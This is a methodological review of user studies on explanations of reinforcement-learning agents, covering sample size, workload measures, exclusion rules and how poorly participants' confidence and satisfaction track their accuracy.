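For a participant whose true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of the score is 0.25 with 4 questions, 0.20 with 6 and 0.14 with 12. That participant has a 31% chance of scoring 25% or less on a 4-question test, but only a 7% chance on a 12-question test. Asking 6 questions per explanation instead of 4 would make individual scores only a little more precise, while asking 12 would nearly halve the error. Participants in Towers and colleagues' study took about 53 seconds per question, including time spent on instructions, so 36 questions would take at most about 32 minutes at the same pace.

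Most of these studies compare group averages, which also depend on the number of participants. If people's true levels have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average for $N$ people is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}$$

Extra questions shrink only the second term in the brackets, while extra participants shrink both. The table assumes 50% accuracy and an invented $\sigma$ of 0.15:

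| Participants | Questions each | Error in one person's score | Error in the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.038 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.038 |

Doubling the number of participants improves the estimate of the average as much as tripling the number of questions, without lengthening the survey. A longer test is worth the extra time when researchers want to know about individuals, such as how many people understood an agent.

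A study can also cover more scenes without lengthening anyone's session. Towers and colleagues prepared 80 combinations of game state and goal and gave each participant only some of them. If Amitai and colleagues had drawn each participant's four scenes from a larger pool, the COViz studies would have taken no longer and would have shown whether the results held across scenes.

### Time as a sign of effort

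Towers and colleagues used a hidden timer to record how long people spent on each question. For three of the four kinds of explanation, the times for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.632 to 0.900). When given descriptions of the next action, participants took longer on correct answers (p = 0.029). Towers and colleagues suggest that these participants used the extra time to imagine how the move could serve each goal. That is plausible, but four tests would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about 11% of the time.

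They also compared each person's total time with their accuracy over all 16 questions and found a correlation of 0.325. They call this weak and conclude that slower participants were not significantly more accurate. But with 100 participants, a correlation of 0.325 has a p-value of about 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Time accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores (0.325²), and the true link is probably stronger, because luck strongly affects a score based on 16 questions.

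The correlation does not show that thinking for longer makes people more accurate. Careful people may both take longer and understand more, and people who click through at random are fast and inaccurate. Time is easy to record, but a slow answer may come from hard thinking, slow reading or a phone call, and a quick one from a clear explanation or a participant who has given up. Towers and colleagues counted any time over 60 seconds as 60 seconds to limit the effect of interruptions.

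### Questionnaires and comments

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used questionnaire, asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and success. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) used it to measure workload. The paper's 2023 preprint describes two alternatives that don't rely on participants' own ratings. Researchers can give participants a second task and see how well they cope, or record their heart rate, skin response or eye movements. The physical measurements are intrusive and difficult to make outside a laboratory, so they would not suit the online surveys that most of these studies used.

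A high NASA-TLX score does not necessarily mean that an explanation is bad. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of cognitive load:

- **Intrinsic load** comes from the problem itself, such as working out what a car prioritises.
- **Germane load** comes from learning what an explanation means and applying it.
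- **Extraneous load** comes from effort unrelated to the problem, such as hunting for the relevant bar in a crowded chart.

Designers want to reduce extraneous load, the mental effort caused by how information is presented, but NASA-TLX does not separate it from intrinsic and germane load. Participants who rate a bar chart as demanding may be thinking hard about the agent's trade-offs, or they may be confused by the chart.

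Participants' comments are even weaker evidence. Amitai and colleagues suggest that participants ranked the combined display last because of mental overload, and quote one who found it "too confusing for me". Elsewhere in the paper, they take the high scores with that display as a sign that it did not impose excessive load, and quote another participant who found the separate explanations more confusing. They did not measure load in either study, so neither claim has much support. The combined display also came last in the session, when participants were probably most tired. Giving participants the NASA-TLX after each explanation, and varying the order, would have tested directly whether the combined display overloaded them.

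### Saliency maps and reward bars together

Anderson and colleagues measured both understanding and effort. They invited 124 students, none of whom was studying computer science or had taken an AI course, to two-hour laboratory sessions. The students watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted which object the tank would attack and then saw what it did. A control group saw only the game. After each decision, a second group also saw saliency maps explaining it, a third saw reward decomposition bars, and a fourth saw both. At the end, all the students described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

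Students who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). The bars seem to have contributed, because the two groups that saw them did better than the two that did not (p = 0.012). For example, all eight students who noticed that the agent gave needless weight to the risk of damaging its own side had seen the bars.

But students who saw the bars also reported more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007). Anderson and colleagues chose this comparison after looking at a plot of the four groups, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

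Anderson and colleagues also tested whether the two explanations together added more time pressure than the sum of what each added separately. Students who saw both explanations reported significantly more added pressure than the sum for bars alone and saliency maps alone (p = 0.015, or about 0.03 in a two-sided test). However, as the researchers acknowledge, these students saw four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only saliency maps saw one. The greater pressure may have come from the three additional rows rather than from combining two kinds of explanation.

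Seeing both explanations did not reliably help students predict the agent. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to information overload. At one of these points, a student in the control group correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a student who had seen both explanations tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong. This pattern could also be due to chance. If the groups were equally good at predicting, the pattern would have a 1 in 12 chance of appearing at any given decision point, and about a 10% chance of appearing at three or more of the 14.

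No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. However, everyone saw the decisions in the same order, so if the later ones were harder, that difficulty could have hidden anything students learned from the later explanations.

The bars may also have drawn students' attention away from the game. When students explained their predictions, those who had seen only bars mentioned the current state of the game less often than the other groups did. Many students who had seen bars predicted the next chart and inferred the agent's action from it. The chart and the game map were in separate parts of the screen, and each decision had a time limit, so time spent on one left less for the other.

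### How much detail to give

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned an experiment on explaining rewards of different complexity. They expected descriptions of the reward components to work best for simple rewards, and demonstrations of the agent's behaviour to work best for complex ones.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, found that people understood a reward less well, and reported a higher workload, when it had more components. Telling people the reward directly was still effective for both simple and complex rewards, but full or nearly full information increased workload. Grouping related components into broader ones supported understanding better than any other method except direct information, and it reduced workload when the reward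 was complex. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, reports a similar trade-off across a series of experiments, some of which gave people several tasks at once. She adds that the best grouping depends on the situation and the user.

Sanneman and colleagues measured this trade-off in two experiments. In the first, people planned routes across a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. The explanation was a heat map in which a program had merged the squares into one to eight regions. The *complexity* of a map is the number of bits of information that a region gives about which square a person is looking at. Its *distortion* is the average squared error when someone predicts each square's reward as well as the map allows:

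$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the reward of square $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. For example, suppose there are only four squares, with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1:

| Regions | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.8 | 1 bit | 0.82 |
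| Four separate squares | 2 bits | 0 |

Both maps with two regions are equally complex, but one tells people almost everything about the rewards and the other tells them nothing useful.

People understood the rewards better when distortion was low. Sanneman and colleagues tested two grids, one where rewards changed gradually and one where they were random. Distortion had correlations of −0.97 and −0.83, respectively, with people's ability to rank features by importance, and −0.63 and −0.68 with their ability to plan a good route. Workload rose with complexity in the random grid (0.53, p < 0.001), but the correlation was not significant in the gradual grid (0.23, p = 0.13). When both grids were analyzed together, allowing for differences between people, the workload score rose by about 34 points for each extra bit of complexity.

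In the second experiment, the rewards depended on colours. The heat map was separate from the grid where people planned their routes, so they had to translate between the two. Lower distortion still helped people rank features, but it did not significantly improve their routes (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step may be one reason.

In the fitted results, workload for the simplest possible map was 156 points in the second experiment and 80 in the first. The 76-point difference is as large as the effect of adding more than two bits to a map in the first experiment, where maps ranged from 0 to about 2.5 bits. The experiments involved different people and tasks, so the layout may not be the only cause. But the position of an explanation on the screen could affect workload as much as the amount of detail in it.

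A similar approach could simplify the Highway charts. Showing only the differences between the chosen action and one alternative would cut the 120 bars per car to 24. However, Sanneman and colleagues showed people the rewards themselves in simplified form, while Highway participants had to infer an agent's priorities from its decisions, so the effect on workload might differ.

### Shorter explanations are not always easier

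An explanation can be shortened by leaving out what the reader already knows. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with an agent in a maze. People memorised the rule followed by a player called Alice, who moved up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stayed put if blocked. They then used a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict the agent's next move. A complete tree always gave the move, while a contrastive tree gave it only where the agent differed from Alice and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as her.

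Small trees had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten. Each person answered eight questions, covering every combination of sizes with both kinds of tree. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and adjusted for each person's average response time, so that slow readers did not distort the comparison.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty |
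|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | no significant difference (p = 0.052) | complete easier (p = 0.002) |
| Small | Large | complete faster (p = 0.004) | complete easier (p = 0.011) |
| Large | Large | complete faster (p < 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Large | Small | no significant difference (p = 0.68) | no significant difference (p = 0.23) |

People were no faster with the contrastive tree, even when it was about half the size of the complete one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any row, but the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. For example, people were right 83% of the time with a small complete tree and 72% of the time with a large contrastive one.

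COViz also contrasts the path an agent took with an alternative, but it shows both on the screen, so viewers have nothing to memorise. It may therefore not require the extra effort that Narayanan and colleagues suspect.

### Differences in format and order

Several studies changed the format of an explanation along with its content. Septon and colleagues paired bars with still images instead of clips, the COViz studies compared a video with a chart, and Towers and colleagues compared a video, a picture and two kinds of text, one of them with a chart. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the video led to by far the highest accuracy, but it was also the only explanation that showed the agent playing over several seconds. They could have separated format from content by describing the same clips in words to another group. If accuracy stayed high, the information in the clips would matter more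 than the moving images.

The quality of the instructions can differ too. Some of Towers and colleagues' participants wrote that the task or the explanations confused them, and the researchers would spend more time improving the descriptions in a future study. Participants may therefore score poorly because they never learned how to read an explanation, even if it contained the right information.

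In the second COViz study, Amitai and colleagues randomised the order of the two single explanations but always showed the combined display last, because it seemed more natural to introduce each part first. Practice with both parts could have raised participants' scores on the combined display, while fatigue from answering questions about two other cars could have lowered them.

The first COViz study avoided this problem because it was between-subjects. The combined display beat reward decomposition by 0.19 in that study and by 0.15 in the second. If practice had produced much of the advantage, the gap should have been larger in the second study. Practice and tiredness may have cancelled each other out in the second study, but neither can explain the first study's result.

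### Who is left out of the results

Online studies attract some people who click through without reading, and researchers try to remove them. Amitai and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or who finished more than two standard deviations faster than the average. The rule about time may exclude nobody. Suppose ten people take 2, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18 and 45 minutes. The mean is 15 minutes and the standard deviation is 11.4, so the cut-off is

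$$15 - 2 \times 11.4 = -7.8 \text{ minutes}$$

The cut-off is negative, as it is whenever the standard deviation is more than half the mean, so the rule keeps the person who took 2 minutes. Without the person who took 45 minutes, perhaps because they went to lunch, the mean would be 11.7 minutes, the standard deviation 4.6 and the cut-off about 2.4, and the rule would remove the fastest person. A fixed minimum, such as the time it takes to play all the clips once, would be more reliable.

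The first COViz study excluded 32 of 147 participants (22%), while the second excluded only one of 50, although the researchers describe the same exclusion rules for both. The four groups in the first study ended with 27 to 31 people each, but Amitai and colleagues do not report how many were excluded from each group. If every group began with about 37 people, the combined display group lost about ten and the reward decomposition group about six. If all of these people had scored 0.33, the level expected from guessing among three options, including them would lower the average from 0.64 to 0.56 for the combined display and from 0.45 to 0.43 for reward decomposition. The combined display would still lead by 0.13, so uneven exclusions are unlikely to explain its advantage.

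In the GANterfactual-RL experiment, Huber and colleagues had final groups of 30, 28 and 23, partly because they excluded people who never looked at an altered frame. Their results therefore describe people who used the explanation, rather than everyone who received it. A developer deciding whether to add altered frames to a tool would also want to know about the people who ignored them, so it would be useful to report results both with and without the excluded participants.

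Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of 87 people for failing practice questions. These exclusions do not favour either kind of explanation, because everyone who remained used both, but they do limit the results to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. Towers and colleagues also removed people who failed an introductory test, but they had no attention checks later in the survey and would add some next time.

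### Small samples and payment

Amitai and colleagues justify their sample size by saying that it matches earlier studies in the field. This does not show that the sample was large enough to detect the differences they cared about. Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large observed difference will be statistically significant.

The number of participants can also make a study look more precise than it is. Anderson and colleagues had 124 students but randomly assigned explanations to 55 sessions of one to six students rather than to individuals. Students in the same session had the same instructor and surroundings, so their results may be more alike than those from different sessions. Sanneman and colleagues kept 45 people in each experiment but spread them over 15 explanations, so only about three people saw each explanation of a given reward. That is enough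 to look for an overall trend but not to judge any particular map.

Payment may affect how hard people try. Towers and colleagues paid everyone £5 regardless of their answers. Amitai and colleagues paid $3 plus bonuses of up to 90 cents for correct answers. Sanneman and colleagues paid $7 or $10, with a further $20 for the highest performers. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to study a difficult chart, but a bonus for only the top performers may do little to motivate people who think they can't win it. Payment doesn't bias comparisons between groups in the same study, because everyone in a study had the same terms. The differences in payment between studies are another reason not to compare their scores. People may also read an explanation more carefully for a bonus than they would as passengers in a car.

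## Whether confidence and satisfaction track accuracy

Many of these studies also asked participants how sure they were of their answers, how satisfied they were with the explanation, or which explanation they preferred. These self-reports often did not match the scores. In the first COViz study, the group that got the fewest questions right was the most satisfied on average.

### What the ratings measure

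In the studies by Septon and colleagues and Amitai and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("not confident at all") to 5 ("very confident"). Both teams measured satisfaction with statements adapted from a questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues. In the original, people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements, for example that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail or shows how accurate the system is. Septon and colleagues used five statements and a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that the clips or graphs helped the participant recognise agents' strategies.

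Amitai and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.9 for their version, which means people answered its statements very consistently. The statements therefore seem to measure one thing, but that could be understanding, enjoyment or ease of reading.

To test the questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which of its statements were essential. They also had eight volunteers use it to rate deliberately good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The published version has a maximum of 40 points, so the volunteers must have used a different version. Neither test measured whether people who gave high ratings had understood more.

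Hoffman and colleagues dropped the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" after many of the 35 raters found it confusing. Septon and colleagues kept a version of it. Agreeing with this statement is a complaint, so researchers have to reverse its rating before averaging, but Septon and colleagues do not mention doing so. Someone who rated it 2 and the other four statements 6 would average 6.0 with the reversal and 5.2 without it. Without the reversal, agreeing that an explanation contains irrelevant details would raise its score.

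### Satisfaction and preference in the COViz studies

The table compares average ratings with the correctness rates. Satisfaction is out of 7 and confidence out of 5.

| Study and display | Correctness rate | Satisfaction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, summary only | 0.31 | 5.40 | not reported |
| 1, COViz | 0.42 | 4.90 | 4.04 |
| 1, reward decomposition | 0.45 | 5.06 | 3.80 |
| 1, both | 0.64 | 5.29 | 4.03 |
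| 2, COViz | 0.40 | 5.16 | 3.93 |
| 2, reward decomposition | 0.48 | 5.06 | 4.02 |
| 2, both | 0.63 | 5.04 | 3.83 |

None of the differences in satisfaction or confidence was significant. The summary-only group's lead is therefore weak evidence that less informative displays please people more. If individual satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 30 would be about 0.6 points, which is more than the largest gap in the table.

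The order of the three explanations also changed between the studies. Satisfaction rose with accuracy in the first study but fell slightly as accuracy increased in the second. A researcher could not have told from the satisfaction ratings alone that one display led to far more correct answers than the others.

Participants in the second study also ranked the three explanations. Of the 49, 28 (57%) ranked COViz first and 26 (53%) ranked the combined display last, although participants were most accurate with the combined display. If they had ranked at random, about 16 would have put it last, and the chance of 26 or more doing so would have been less than 1%. The dislike is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, whether or not mental overload explains it.

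The combined display looks much less popular in the ranking than in the satisfaction ratings, because a ranking forces people to put something last. Its average satisfaction rating was 5.04, only 0.12 below COViz's and well above the neutral point of 4. Most participants seem to have found all three displays acceptable but preferred the simpler ones.

### Ratings in the other experiments

On Highway, Septon and colleagues found no difference in confidence or satisfaction among the four groups, although the bars raised accuracy. In Pacman, satisfaction averaged 4.93 in the baseline group, which was also the least accurate, and between 5.34 and 5.39 in the other three groups. But people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars were about as satisfied as people who saw bars, although the latter scored much higher.

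Huber and colleagues found a clearer conflict between satisfaction and accuracy. After describing the agents' strategies, the control group, which saw no altered frames, rated its satisfaction 3.77 out of 5 on average. The group with the older method averaged 3.20 (p = 0.004), although it was somewhat more accurate. The GANterfactual-RL group was the most accurate, but a one-sided test of whether its satisfaction was higher than the control group's gave p = 0.996. The opposite test would have given about 0.004, so this group was probably less satisfied than the control group.

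Attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain this, because the GANterfactual-RL group had the most positive attitude and the control group the least. Huber and colleagues suggest that interpreting the frames took effort and that visual flaws annoyed people. The groups also rated different things. The control group judged ordinary game frames, which have no visual flaws, and had never seen an explanation, so they would not have noticed that one was missing.

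Ratings and scores agreed better in *RACCER*, which compared its own altered game states with those from GANterfactual-RL. Participants rated the *RACCER* explanations as significantly more useful, and predicted the agents' actions more accurately with them (76% against 71%, p = 0.0185). When they then had to choose which of two agents would keep costs low and which would finish quickly, the *RACCER* group was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%. That difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50%. Explanations that users rate as useful can therefore help with one task and be of little use for another.

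### Are people right when they feel sure?

Towers and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every answer in their goal-identification study, so their data can show whether people know which of their own answers are right, which group averages cannot. The table gives the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
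|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar training situations | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Forecasts of future reward | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
| Descriptions of the next action | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency maps | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

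With the clips, accuracy rose steadily from "unconfident" to "very confident". The 80% at the lowest confidence level is four correct answers out of five, and one more mistake would have made it 60%. Each figure in that column is based on 16 answers or fewer. Each participant answered four questions per explanation, so a few people could have supplied most of the answers behind a figure.

Even with the clips, participants' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence, scored from 1 to 5, and whether an answer was right was 0.11. For the other three explanations, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.05. Of the 1,200 answers about those three, participants gave 588 with confidence or high confidence, and 29.3% of these were right. They gave 236 without confidence, and 27.5% of these were right.

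Among participants who saw descriptions of the next action, only 10 of 48 very confident answers were correct. This does not show that confidence made people less accurate, because the 95% interval, about 12% to 34%, includes both the 25% expected from guessing and the 28.7% that participants averaged with this explanation. Accuracy was almost identical at the three middle confidence levels, although Towers and colleagues describe it as falling with each step up in confidence. It falls steadily only after merging the two lowest levels and the two highest, which gives 33%, 29% and 28%, and chance could easily produce differences that small. The figures do show that a developer should not trust a very confident answer more than any other.

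Towers and colleagues call their participants overconfident, which is fair because they felt sure and did little better than guessing. However, "confident" does not correspond to a particular percentage. Asking participants for the probability that each answer was right would show how overconfident they were. Someone who gave an average probability of 70% and got 35% of the answers right would be overconfident by 35 percentage points.

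After each set of four questions, participants also rated the explanation as a whole from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Overall confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Help in understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar training situations | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecasts of future reward | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Descriptions of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
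| Saliency maps | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The clips scored highest on every measure. Descriptions of the next action were rated almost as high for understanding but led to little more than half the accuracy. A sentence such as "Pacman will move left" is easy to understand, so participants may have rated their understanding of the sentence rather than of the agent's goal.

Participants also cannot check whether an explanation is accurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify charts, using highlights that were supposed to mark the part of the chart the AI relied on. The highlights overlapped with the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights. This result was exploratory,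 but it suggests that self-reports may be least informative when an explanation is faulty. That matters for reward decomposition, where a flaw in training can make the bars wrong without any visible sign.

### Preferences can change with the task

Amitai and colleagues compare the unpopularity of their combined display to an earlier finding in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Buçinca and colleagues ran one experiment with a *proxy task*, a simplified stand-in for what people would really do with a system, and one with a realistic task. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given level. The AI was right 75% of the time.

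In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the realistic task, participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations saw both photographs of similar meals and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
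| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Realistic task: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Realistic task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Realistic task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Realistic task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the tasks. In the realistic task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but were significantly worse at noticing the AI's mistakes when shown the lists (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who have to study an explanation prefer the one that takes less thought, while people who can ignore it rely on the AI and are impressed by an explanation that looks competent. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

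People preferred ingredient lists, and their overall accuracy with them was about the same as with similar meals, because the AI was usually right. Weighting the last two rows by how often the AI was right and wrong gives 74% accuracy with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. By the same figures, accuracy would be higher with ingredient lists if the AI had been right more than about 83% of the time. So whether people prefer the better explanation can depend on how often the system is wrong.

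Ranking a car's priorities is also a proxy task, since the survey tells participants to study the car. The 57% who put COViz first might choose differently if they were passengers trying to get somewhere. But the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues give reason to doubt accuracy scores too. The two explanations produced identical scores in the proxy task, so those scores didn't predict that one would be better at exposing the AI's mistakes.

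### What self-reports are good for

An explanation helps only people who look at it. If a survey requires everyone to look, its accuracy scores cannot measure how many would choose to. Gyevnar and Towers value self-reports partly because they indicate whether people will adopt an explanation.

The COViz results show how the two kinds of evidence could fit together. Suppose people who ignore an explanation score 0.31, like the summary-only group, and people who open the combined display score 0.64. If everyone opened COViz, the average would be 0.42. The combined display would do better than that as long as more than a third of people opened it:

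$$0.31 + u\,(0.64 - 0.31) > 0.42 \quad\text{when}\quad u > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

where $u$ is the share who open it. An unpopular explanation can therefore still be the better choice, but not if almost everyone avoids it. A ranking only hints at $u$. Counting how many people open each display when they are free to skip it would measure it directly.

Self-reports can also reveal confusion that a score misses. In the study by Towers and colleagues, forecasts of future reward had the lowest average rating on all three questions, but ranked second in accuracy because a minus sign revealed one goal. Participants who said that the forecasts had not helped them understand were probably right, despite the high accuracy. Comments can also show what to fix. One of Huber and colleagues' participants wrote that the altered frames "would have worked better if there were fewer or no artifacts".

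An accuracy score can show that an explanation helped people answer a particular kind of question about particular agents. Confidence ratings for individual answers can show whether people know when they might be wrong, but only if researchers compare the ratings with the answer key. Satisfaction ratings and rankings can show which explanation people like, and rankings are better at detecting a preference between explanations that are all acceptable. Some researchers still treat satisfaction ratings as evidence of understanding. *CausalXRL*, for example, assesses explainability by asking participants whether they agree that the explanations were satisfying, sufficient and helpful for understanding, and takes high ratings as a sign that its local causal models were highly effective.

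Group averages also don't show whether the more satisfied people within each group understood more, which could be true even if the groups were equally satisfied on average. Amitai and colleagues have a satisfaction rating and a score for every participant, so they could calculate the correlation within each group without running another study.
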